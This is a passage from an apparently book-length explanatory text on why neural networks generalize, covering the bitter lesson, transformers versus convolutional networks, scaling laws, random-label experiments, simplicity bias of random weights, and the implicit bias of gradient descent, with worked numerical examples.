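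Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During one research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems to be the only way to do better. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the methods that can use it do best. He names two such methods, search and learning. He would build in only general methods for discovering structure and leave out what people have already discovered about space, objects and symmetry.

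Sutton's argument is about computing more than data, since one of his examples, the 1997 chess program, relied little on learning. His examples also show which approach won, but they don't measure how much the winner still relied on built-in assumptions. For example, the vision networks he praised used convolution, which builds in an assumption about images.

People often cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to scale up language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about this in a 2025 interview (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton wasn't sure that language models were a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive amounts of computing, but they also rely on a lot of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He thinks general methods have "totally won" against hand-built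 knowledge so far, but he described the bitter lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

He also told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it is trained on, but that nothing in it makes the solution work well on new ones. When networks do generalize well, he thinks it is because people tried many designs and kept the ones that did. "The researchers did it," he said. If so, human judgment still shapes the result through the choice of design, even when nobody writes any knowledge down as rules. (Other researchers think gradient descent does have helpful preferences of its own.)

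### Transformers and photographs

Image recognition is a good place to test the data view, because we can state precisely what some architectures assume about images. Take a picture with three pixels in the top row (p1, p2, p3) and three in the bottom row (p4, p5, p6). A layer that computes two outputs from six pixels would normally have 12 weights. A *convolution* has only four, which it uses twice:

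output 1 = f1·p1 + f2·p2 + f3·p4 + f4·p5

output 2 = f1·p2 + f2·p3 + f3·p5 + f4·p6

Each output depends only on a block of neighboring pixels, and both outputs detect the same pattern in different places. These are sensible assumptions about photographs, since a cat on the left of a picture would still be a cat on the right.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, dropped most of this. They cut each picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and fed the patches to a transformer as if they were words. A picture 224 pixels square gives 196 patches. Every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on, and at the start of training the network has no information about which patches are adjacent.

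Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained each network on a large collection of labeled images (*pretraining*), then trained it a little more on the task they wanted to test (*fine-tuning*). The main test was ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories. When ImageNet was the only training data, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of comparable size. With 300 million images from a private Google collection, the transformers scored higher. In one series of tests on parts of that collection, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used a similar amount of computation when both learned from 9 million images, but better when they learned from 90 million or more. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has nearly the same phrase.

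In a controlled comparison by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the computation that convolutional networks needed to reach the same accuracy. Their headline results make the difference look larger. One transformer reached 87.76% on ImageNet after about one-fifteenth of the pretraining computation that an earlier convolutional network had needed to reach 87.54%, but they point out that training schedules and optimizers also affect efficiency.

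In the trained transformers, the numbers that represent each patch's position had become more alike for patches that were close together or in the same row or column. Parts of the early layers combined information only from nearby patches, much as a convolution does. With enough photos, the network learned some of what engineers build into a convolutional network. This is some of the best evidence for the data view, though the transformer still had a few built-in assumptions, because it worked on square patches and processed them all with the same weights.

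Convolutional networks soon caught up with vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes one that combined many existing design improvements and competed well with the best transformers. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on a huge collection of labeled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours per network on Google AI chips. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, these networks matched the accuracy that other researchers had reported for transformers trained with similar amounts of computing, and the best reached 90.4%.

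So the transformers' lead in 2020 doesn't show that convolution limits a network once data is plentiful. Smith and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that networks with fewer built-in assumptions perform better, but it supports the idea that architecture hardly matters at scale.

### Does any architecture get there?

In 2023, OpenAI employee jbetker went further, arguing in *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* that almost all models with enough weights and training time converge to the same point if they learn from the same data. For example, large image generators built on convolutions produce the same images as those built on transformers. jbetker concludes that a model's behavior depends on its dataset and "nothing else", and that the architecture and optimizer only affect how efficiently training uses computing to approximate the data.

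This account is based on experience and includes no measurements. Models that all imitate one dataset well must behave alike on typical examples from it, but they can still differ elsewhere. For example, the two XOR networks agreed on every setting of the switches but disagreed when both sliders were halfway. The phrase "enough weights and training time" also doesn't specify how much is enough, and for some architectures it may be more than anyone can afford.

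Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested an architecture that should be very bad at images: the *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, a plain network in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. If somebody scrambled the pixels of every photo in the same way, an MLP could learn from the scrambled photos just as well as from the originals. A convolutional network would do much worse, because neighboring pixels would no longer belong together.

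The researchers compared MLPs with a small convolutional network on several sets of images, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photos in 10 and 100 categories. *Augmentation* means training on altered copies of the images, which here were flipped, cropped or blended. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
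|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.7 |
| MLP with augmentation | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.7 |
| MLP with augmentation, pretrained on 12 million images | 94.2 | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| Convolutional network with augmentation, no pretraining | 93.2 | 75.6 | 69.7 |

Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can make up for a lack of inductive bias. It did on the CIFAR tests, but the MLP needed 12 million extra images to match a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR's own 50,000. On ImageNet, the MLP remained far behind. Its score rose to 51.5% when the researchers averaged its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image, which suggests that it had trouble finding off-center objects. All their experiments ran on a single graphics card, so they don't show what an MLP could do with billions of images.

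Augmentation mattered even more than these figures show. Without it, an MLP pretrained on the 12 million images reached 69.9% on CIFAR-10, while an MLP trained only on CIFAR-10, but with augmentation and for many more passes, reached 75.4%. Augmentation adds altered copies of existing photographs, and these carry a person's knowledge that a flipped picture of a cat still shows a cat. Engineers can thus leave an assumption out of the architecture but reintroduce it through the training data, where its effect is easy to mistake for that of data alone.

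A large enough MLP can compute anything that a convolutional network can, because a convolution is a special case of an ordinary layer, with many weights set to zero and the rest repeated. Bachmann and colleagues mention an experiment in which d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network for a while, converted it into the equivalent MLP and continued training. The MLP did well if the convolutional network had trained for long enough before the conversion. Good weights therefore existed for the MLP, and the architecture affected whether training found them.

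### The slope and the offset

Whether such differences matter in the long run depends on how they change with scale. For many kinds of network, researchers have found that the error E falls in a regular way as the amount of computing C grows. Leaving out a small correction that Bachmann and colleagues use, this *scaling law* is

E(C) = a·C^(−α) + E∞

Here E∞ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls, and the offset a determines how high it starts.

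If two architectures have the same exponent α and the same E∞ but different offsets, the worse one always needs the same multiple of computing to match the better one. A factor of three will soon stop mattering if computing keeps getting cheaper. But if the exponents differ, the multiple keeps growing as the error falls. Suppose two architectures start with the same error but have exponents of 0.30 and 0.25. To cut the removable error to a quarter, the first needs about 100 times as much computing as it started with, and the second needs 256 times. To cut it to a sixteenth, they need about 10,000 and 65,000 times as much. The second architecture therefore goes from needing about 2.5 times as much computing as the first to needing about 6 times as much.

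If architecture changed only the offset, someone who credits data and scale could argue that it only changes the resources needed for learning by a constant factor. The factor of two to four between transformers and convolutional networks looks like such a difference. The MLPs also followed scaling laws, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 depending on the test. Halving the removable error takes about seven times the computing with an exponent of 0.35, and more than 300 times with 0.12. When Bachmann and colleagues removed the shortcut connections from their MLPs, the scaling behavior stayed almost the same, with a slightly weaker slope.

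The MLPs also did best when extra computing went more toward examples than parameters. A transformer does best when both grow equally, so 100 times the computing allows 10 times as many of each. For the MLPs, the best split was about 5 times the parameters and 20 times the examples. Bachmann and colleagues take this as a sign of weak inductive bias, since a network with fewer built-in assumptions about images has more to learn from examples.

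For language, some evidence suggests that architecture can change the scaling exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The two had different exponents, so the benefit of replacing the LSTM grew with scale. Many of the smaller improvements the paper examined made little difference to scaling.

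*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares scaling laws to physical laws found by measurement, such as Hooke's law for springs, and lists predicting scaling laws as an open problem. An engineer can use a fitted curve to predict how much better a larger network will be, but the curve doesn't explain why the network generalizes at all, or why the exponent has the value it does.

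### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, tested what happens when the data has no pattern to find. They replaced the label on each of the 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10 with a random one of the ten categories, so one frog might be labeled "truck" and the next "ship". They trained standard networks on these labels without changing the settings.

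The networks learned all of the random labels. These are the results for one of them, trained without augmentation or weight decay:

| Labels | Accuracy on training photos | Accuracy on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

Random guessing would also give 10% accuracy. With augmentation and weight decay, the network trained on correct labels reached 89%, so those techniques helped but were not the main reason it generalized. Training on random labels took only a small multiple of the usual time. The networks could also fit photos with shuffled pixels and images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit every example, and accuracy on new photos fell as the share of random labels rose. On ImageNet, a larger network learned about 95% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

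Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network doesn't have to be very large to do this. For n examples with d input numbers each, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and 2n + d weights can fit any labels whatsoever:

1. Use d weights to give every example a different position along a line.
2. Use n more weights to make n hidden units, each of which switches on just before one of the examples.
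3. Go along the line from left to right and choose each unit's output weight so that the total is right for its example. Units further along are still off, so later choices never spoil earlier ones.

For CIFAR-10, this comes to about 103,000 weights. The network in the table had about 1.6 million.

The experiment partly supports the data view. The photos, the network and the optimizer were the same in both rows of the table, so the drop from 86% to 10% must come from the labels. No architecture can generalize if the labels have nothing to do with the photos.

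But fitting the data can't be the explanation either, because the network fit both sets of labels perfectly. If CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photos were added to the training set, each with a wrong label, a network that can learn 50,000 random labels could very probably learn these 60,000 too. So there are almost certainly weights that get every original training photo right and every test photo wrong. Training on the correct labels could have ended at those weights, since they fit the training data perfectly, so something other than fit steered it away from them.

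Traditional learning theory often explains generalization by the size of the model class. If a class is too small to fit random labels, a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. For example, a short rule list that is right about thousands of defendants is unlikely to be right by luck. A good fit from a network that can fit anything does not provide the same evidence. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) report in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that, after much investigation, it is still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks, with meaningful results on both sides.

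### Nineteen inputs

The example with ten switches showed that a learner needs some preference among the functions that fit its data. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with functions whose input and output are both whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose we learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)?

Each of the 16 remaining inputs could have any of 19 outputs, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the data. Fixing f(0) at any one value leaves 19¹⁵ of them, so every answer is equally common.

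More data doesn't change this. Even after we have seen the outputs for 18 of the 19 inputs, 19 functions still fit, and each gives a different output for the last one. Averaged over all possible functions, every learner gets one in 19 of the unseen inputs right. This is a version of the No Free Lunch theorem.

Most people would still guess that f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits. But in clock arithmetic with 19 hours, another function fits too:

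f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero at all three inputs we have seen, but this function gives f(0) = 9. One piece of advice from learning theory is to choose a small class of functions, and the class of straight lines ax + b has only 361 members. The class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b also has 361 members, and it includes the strange function but not f(x) = x, so we can't use size to choose between the two classes.

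The view that data explains learning is compatible with all of this. Sutton, for example, wants to build in general methods for finding structure, and those methods also have a bias. The reasonable version of the view is that a weak, general bias is enough when there is plenty of data.

In the 19-value example, more data can make up for a weaker assumption. Two observations determine the function if we assume it is a straight line, but we need four if we assume only that it is a polynomial with no power higher than x³. With three observations, 19 of these polynomials still fit, each with a different value for f(0), and a fourth observation leaves only one. Similarly, an MLP can match a convolutional network on some tests if it sees many more photos.

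But the bias can't be arbitrarily weak. Polynomials with powers up to x¹⁸ include every possible function on these inputs, so if that is all we assume, we have to see all 19 values. The bias also has to suit the task. The function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but any polynomial with no power higher than x³ gets at least nine of its 19 values wrong.

### Learning the bias from earlier tasks

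Perhaps the bias itself can come from data. The MLP pretrained on 12 million images did much better on CIFAR than one trained from scratch, so it had learned something useful from the earlier task. People also bring a lifetime of experience to a new problem, and evolution shaped their brains over a much longer time.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that the same counting argument applies to whole tasks. There are 19¹⁹ functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, about 2 × 10²⁴. Suppose a learner faces a series of tasks, each with one of these functions as its answer, and sees the full answer to every task so far. Among the series that fit what the learner has seen, each of the 19¹⁹ functions is equally common as the next answer. Past tasks therefore help the learner predict the next answer only if it already favors some series of tasks over others.

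In a toy model that applies this argument to evolution, each creature in a very large population has genes that compute some function from 19 inputs to 19 outputs. Every day all the creatures receive the same input, and a creature survives only if its output equals its input. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If every possible function was equally common at the start, only one creature in 19 survives any new input on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

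This doesn't mean that learning from earlier tasks fails, since pretraining plainly works. It means that pretraining works only because the learner had some suitable preference before the first task. For evolution, Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the starting population was never uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute, such as f(x) = x, would have been more common from the beginning. (They go on to defend a general preference for short programs, known as universal induction.)

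A deep network also has a starting population, which is the set of functions it could compute with different random weights before training. Researchers can sample settings of the weights and count which functions come up most often.

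## The case that network architectures favor simple functions before training

A network's architecture determines which functions it can compute and how many settings of its weights produce each one. Some researchers think these counts explain most of why networks generalize. If far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, a network with random weights will probably compute a simple function even before training.

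### Every setting of one unit

A single threshold unit is small enough to check completely. It has two on/off inputs and outputs 1 when

w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be only −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Each setting computes one of the sixteen possible functions of two switches.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
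| x1; x2; not x1; not x2 | 1 each |
| AND; OR; NOR (on when both switches are down) | 1 each |
| x1 and not x2; x2 and not x1 | 1 each |
| x1 or not x2; x2 or not x1 | 1 each |
| XOR; XNOR (the opposite of XOR); NAND (the opposite of AND) | 0 |

"Always 0" has so many settings because most changes to the weights leave the output at 0. When b is −1, the sum is above zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1, so eight of the nine settings with b = −1 never output 1. The other four settings that never output 1 have b = 0 and no positive weight.

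Suppose the training data has two examples. The output is 0 when both switches are down and also when only the first is up. Four functions fit: "always 0", AND, "x2", and "x2 and not x1". Two of them predict 0 when both switches are up and two predict 1, so counting functions gives no reason to prefer either answer. But 13 of the 15 weight settings that fit the examples predict 0, so a fitting setting picked at random will predict 0 about 87% of the time. Random weights produce some functions more often than others, whereas the No Free Lunch argument treats all functions as equally common.

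The preference helps only if it suits the task. If the light really follows the second switch, 13 of the 15 settings give the wrong answer when both switches are up. Some of the counts also depend on arbitrary choices in the example. "Always 0" has a higher count than "always 1" only because a sum of exactly zero gives an output of 0, and NAND would appear in the list if b could be 2.

### Sampling larger networks

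In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same kind of counting for a real network. The *parameter-function map* is the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights, as we did for the 27 settings above. Their network had seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one on/off output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them.

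The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up. If all the functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the function in rth place was close to

1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common function therefore came up about 1% of the time and the tenth most common about 0.1% of the time. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities cover about 39 orders of magnitude, but nobody can draw enough samples to check the rare end.

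The common functions were all simple. To measure this, the researchers wrote down each function's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and calculated how well the string compresses. A string of zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a string of coin tosses hardly compresses at all. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar results. The probability P of a function f stayed below a limit of the form

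P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

where K(f) is the function's estimated complexity in bits and the constants a and b depend on the network. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

The formula comes from a general theory that also describes how RNA molecules fold. The theory predicts that if a map favors some outputs over others, the favored outputs will be simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it doesn't prove that any particular map has such a bias, so the evidence that networks favor some functions over others comes from the sampling.

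When the researchers trained the network, it made few errors on new inputs if the target function was simple and many if it was close to random. They also gave random weights to a four-layer convolutional network and had it label 1,000 photos from CIFAR-10. The labelings with the highest estimated probability were again the simpler ones, where few photos would change label if altered slightly.

### How strong the preference has to be

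Most functions are complicated, so a random network may still be likely to compute a complicated function even if each simple function is more probable than each complicated one. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If each function's probability falls only as fast as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability for each level grows as 2^(0.2K), and functions of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

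Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by weakening a network's preference for simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with seven on/off inputs and replaced the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function. In tanh networks, this preference weakens as the random starting weights get larger, so they compared networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks where it was 8. They trained each kind from 1,000 different random starts on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations, then tested it on the other 64.

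Networks with large starting weights made far more errors than those with smaller ones when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complicated. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The networks with large starting weights still strongly preferred simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but even this wasn't enough to make up for the huge number of complicated ones. In the networks with small starting weights, the two effects nearly canceled. (The journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the cancellation as exact.)

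Mingard and colleagues also tried rejecting every function above a chosen level of complexity. Raising this limit beyond the complexity of the target made little difference to the networks with small starting weights, because they rarely settled on functions much more complicated than the target. The learner with no preference made more errors as the limit rose. A network that can compute extremely complicated functions can therefore avoid overfitting if it rarely settles on them.

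Larger starting weights also change the path that gradient descent takes, so the optimizer could have caused the extra errors. To check this, the researchers predicted the results without using gradient descent. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the probability that random weights give a function of that complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks had learned.

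Larger starting weights and extra layers also made tanh networks worse at classifying photos from CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits from MNIST, using small training sets of 5,000 photos and 1,000 digits. The researchers could not repeat the full calculation on networks this large, so they argue from the similarity between these results and those of the seven-input case.

### Which functions count as simple

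The tanh results also show that not every network has a strong enough preference for simple functions. The preference depends on the size of the starting weights in tanh networks, but hardly at all in ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and 2025, arguing that the choice of activation function (the nonlinear step, such as ReLU or tanh) changes the preference. An explanation based on the architecture therefore has to include the activation function and, for tanh networks, the size of the starting weights, which many engineers would consider part of the training procedure.

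A function that is simple for a person to describe may not be simple for a network. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied a simplified network whose functions correspond to logical formulas made of "and" conditions joined by "or". Random weights in this network strongly favored functions with short formulas, and training could learn those functions but not the ones with long formulas. A person can describe the staircase light with twenty switches in one sentence, by saying that it is on when an odd number of switches are up, but a formula of this kind needs a separate condition for every such arrangement of the switches, or 524,288 conditions in all.

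Valle Pérez and colleagues expect the functions behind real tasks to be highly structured and therefore simple. That is an assumption about the world, and sampling random weights can't test it.

### Does training change the odds?

Engineers don't choose weights at random, so the preference for simple functions matters only if it persists through training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared random weights with weights found by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples.

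Researchers trained a network to classify 10,000 handwritten digits as even or odd, then tested it on 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label the test digits. The researchers trained the network a million times from different starting weights, stopping each run as soon as the network got every training digit right, and counted how often each labeling of the test digits came up.

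The researchers wanted to compare these counts with the labelings given by random weights that also get every training digit right. Finding such weights by chance would take far too long, so they drew a million labelings from a *Gaussian process*, a mathematical description of the outputs of an extremely wide network with random weights.

| | SGD | Random weights (Gaussian process) |
|---|---|---|
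| Average error on the test digits | 1.88% | 1.61% |
| Share of samples whose labeling came up with both methods | 97.70% | 99.96% |

The same few dozen labelings accounted for 90% of the results from both methods. The random weights did slightly better on average, so in this test SGD contributed nothing to generalization beyond finding weights that fit. Agreement was similar for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for an LSTM on film reviews.

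Training settings still mattered. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the error on the test digits was 1.13% with batches of 32 examples and 2.67% with batches of 512. That difference matters to an engineer, but Mingard and colleagues treat it as a separate question because both figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing. They want to explain why networks generalize at all, and think tuning the optimizer explains only how to make a network that already generalizes a little better.

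The agreement was much weaker when the training data contained wrong labels. After the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels, the average error on 50 test digits was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the random weights. Labelings that both methods produced made up 99.3% of the random-weight results but only 24.3% of the trained networks' results. The researchers suggest that noisy labels weaken the preference for simple functions, so the optimizer can affect the outcome more. Many real datasets contain wrong labels, so this seriously limits the claim that the optimizer hardly matters.

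The small test set is another limit. Doubling it would have required roughly squaring the number of samples, from a million to a trillion. Close agreement on 100 images of digits, sorted into only two categories, may not carry over to thousands of varied photos. An informal summary of the research, *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*, predicts that the optimizer will matter more for some kinds of network.

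Another limitation of the Gaussian process is that it describes a network that doesn't learn new features from its data. The networks that researchers have managed to interpret, such as the one that adds by rotation, had clearly learned some. In his thesis, Mingard reports that SGD matches random sampling for wide networks, but not when networks learn features. Large language models learn many features, so the result for even and odd digits is weak evidence about them.

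### Guess and check

Wilson (2025) reports in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew random weights until the network fit the training data well. These networks generalized about as well as networks trained with SGD. Because no optimizer chose the weights, any preference among the functions that fit the data must come from the architecture and the distribution of the random weights.

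This method is practical only for small problems. For the threshold unit above, 15 of the 27 settings fit the two examples, so finding one takes fewer than two guesses on average. But if each new example rules out half of the remaining settings, fitting 30 examples takes about a billion guesses. A preference that suits the task slows this growth, because more of the settings that fit the old examples also fit the new one. Even so, nobody could guess weights that fit all 50,000 training photos in CIFAR-10.

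Guess and check can show that a network can generalize from a small amount of data without gradient descent, but it can't show that the same explanation holds for a large model trained on millions of examples. Researchers disagree even about small problems, where a later experiment by Peleg and Hein found evidence against this explanation.

### Many copies of a small network

A mathematical argument explains why random weights that fit the data might generalize. Suppose a small network with w units per layer computes the right function. We can build the same function into a larger network with W units per layer. In each layer, w units copy the small network, and we switch off the rest by giving them strongly negative constants. A unit that is off outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can have any value. The weight v in the staircase example was free for the same reason.

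The large network has W² weights between one layer and the next. Of these, about wW have to copy the small network or keep the other units switched off, and the rest are free. Across D layers, about wWD weights are constrained. (If the small network has fewer layers, the extra layers just pass its values along.) If each weight can take q different values and each constrained weight must have one particular value, the share of all settings that compute the right function is at least about

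q^(−wWD)

This is a tiny number, but we only need to compare it with the share of settings that fit the data and then generalize badly. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs has a chance of less than e^(−εn) of getting n independent examples right. So, on average, less than that share of all settings both fits the examples and has an error above ε. These bad settings become rarer than the good ones when

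ε > wWD × ln(q) / n

Suppose that w = 10, W = 100, D = 10 and q = 16. The large network has about 100,000 weights, but only 10,000 are constrained. With a million examples, the formula gives an error of about 2.8%. Counting all the weights would give about 28%.

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) proved a result of this kind for networks whose weights can take only certain separate values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to weights that can take any value within a range. With such weights, the chance of drawing an exact copy of the small network is zero, so each constrained weight needs a little room to vary. In a network with d layers, the effect of small changes can grow exponentially with d, so the amount of room has to shrink exponentially. This multiplies the limit by d, and the error is then at most about

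wdWD / n

apart from logarithms and constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. The theorem assumes the following:

- The training examples are independent draws from one source, the inputs are bounded, and every label is correct.
- A ReLU network with width w and depth d matches the true function on every possible input, to within half of a chosen tolerance.
- The large network is wider than the small one and at least as deep, and its weights lie within a fixed range.
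- The learner chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the weights that fit every training example to within the tolerance.

An "error" here is a prediction that is off by more than the tolerance. The result holds for any small network that explains the data, so nobody has to know w or d in advance.

Nobody could use this learner in practice, and Madhow and Wang call it the "dumbest possible" learning rule. They study it to find out how much of generalization doesn't depend on the optimizer. The theorem shows that choosing weights without regard for simplicity can be enough for generalization, but it doesn't show that gradient descent chooses weights in a similar way. The theorem's limit also gets worse as W and D increase, so it can't explain why larger networks often generalize better than smaller ones.

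Madhow and Wang also prove a version for data with m wrong labels, in which the error is at most about W(wD + m)d / n. For a network 100 units wide with 1% of the labels wrong, the wrong labels alone bring this bound to at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### A bound that isn't special to deep networks

Wilson agrees that networks favor simple functions, but he doesn't think this makes them unusual. He contrasts ruling out some functions entirely, as a linear model does, with what he calls a *soft inductive bias*, which allows every function but favors some over others.

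A small polynomial model shows the difference. Suppose the model is y = c1·x + c2·x² and we have one example, y = 1 at x = 1. Every choice of coefficients with c1 + c2 = 1 fits. If the learner chooses the fit with the smallest c1² + 9·c2², it gets c1 = 0.9 and c2 = 0.1, which is nearly a straight line. If we add a second example, y = 4 at x = 2, the learner switches to y = x², the only choice that fits both.

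Wilson shows that polynomials with many terms can fit pure noise exactly and still generalize well when the data has a simple pattern. He also fits a Gaussian process to CIFAR-10 with some of the labels changed. It matches every training label, but its accuracy on new photos falls steadily as he changes more labels, as it did for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels.

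He argues that long-established theory covers all of these cases. Suppose that, before seeing the data, we give every possible function h a probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ]

where n is the number of independent training examples. The number of functions that the model can compute doesn't appear in the formula.

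Take a function with P(h) = 2^(−1000), and let n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/P(h)) is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 2n, or 100,000, gives about 0.00696, and the square root of that is about 0.083. If the function makes no errors on the training data, then with 95% confidence it is wrong on at most about 8.3% of new inputs.

We can assign a probability of 2^(−1000) to any function with a description 1,000 bits long, or 125 bytes. The guarantee gets weaker as the description gets longer, and with 50,000 examples it becomes useless at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained had about 1.6 million weights, or 3.2 megabytes at 16 bits each. To get any guarantee, we would have to compress it to less than a hundredth of that size. Such compression is possible. Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used a similar bound to guarantee,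 with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 photos.

The bound also explains the experiment with random labels. Recording a random choice among ten categories for each of 50,000 photos takes about 166,000 bits, and the whole list almost never has a shorter description. Any function that reproduces the labels therefore needs a description too long for the bound to guarantee anything.

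Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound, which replaces P(h) with the probability that random weights fit all the training data. If that probability is also 2^(−1000), their formula limits the average error to about 1.4% for the same n and δ. This guarantee is much stronger, but it assumes that training selects roughly at random among the weights that fit. Wilson's bound holds for any optimizer. It also allows any probabilities fixed before seeing the data, even if they differ greatly from those that random weights give.

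For the same reason, Wilson's bound doesn't explain why a trained network computes a function with a short description. Wilson thinks the main reason is that, among weights that fit the data, those that generalize well vastly outnumber those that generalize badly, and he cites the guess-and-check experiment as evidence. But the bound would also hold if the weights that generalize well were rare and gradient descent were good at finding them.

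## The case that the training procedure selects solutions that generalize

An optimizer may favor some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Researchers call this preference *implicit bias* because it comes from the path the optimizer takes rather than from the error that training reduces. A model with two weights is enough to show it.

### One equation and two weights

The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and its only training example has the input (1, 2) and the output 5. The model fits this example whenever w1 + 2w2 = 5, so (5, 0), (3, 1), (−1, 3) and infinitely many other pairs work.

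Suppose both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The second input is twice as large as the first, so the second weight moves twice as far at every step. The weights go from (0, 0) through (0.5, 1) to (1, 2), where the error is zero. A sign-based method uses only the direction in which each weight should change and moves both weights by the same amount, so it ends at (5/3, 5/3).

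| | Gradient descent | Sign-based descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (1, 2) | (5/3, 5/3) |
| Norm, √(w1² + w2²) | 2.24 | 2.36 |
| Prediction for (1, 2) | 5 | 5 |
| Prediction for (1, 0) | 1 | 1.67 |

Both methods fit the example perfectly but give different predictions for the new input (1, 0). The model and the data are the same, so the optimizer alone causes the difference.

Gradient descent found the solution with the smallest norm. Every solution has the form (1 + 2s, 2 − s) for some number s, and its squared norm is 5 + 5s², which is smallest when s = 0. To reach one of the others, the weights would have to move along the direction (2, −1). Moving that way doesn't change the prediction for (1, 2), so the gradient of the error has no component in that direction and gradient descent doesn't move the weights along it.

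The same argument works with more weights and examples. Each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of each training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. The set of all such combinations is called the *span* of the data, and the only solution in it is the one with the smallest norm. Momentum, which carries part of the last step over into the next, and random batches don't change this, because both still add up multiples of the inputs.

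The prediction depends on the starting point and the units. If the weights start at (1, 0) instead of zero, gradient descent ends at (1.8, 1.6) and predicts 1.8 for the new input. If we instead start from zero but record the second input in units half the size, the training input becomes (1, 4), and the prediction for the same new input, (1, 0), is only 0.29. Favoring a small norm therefore helps only when the inputs are scaled so that the right function has a small norm.

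### Training after the errors are gone

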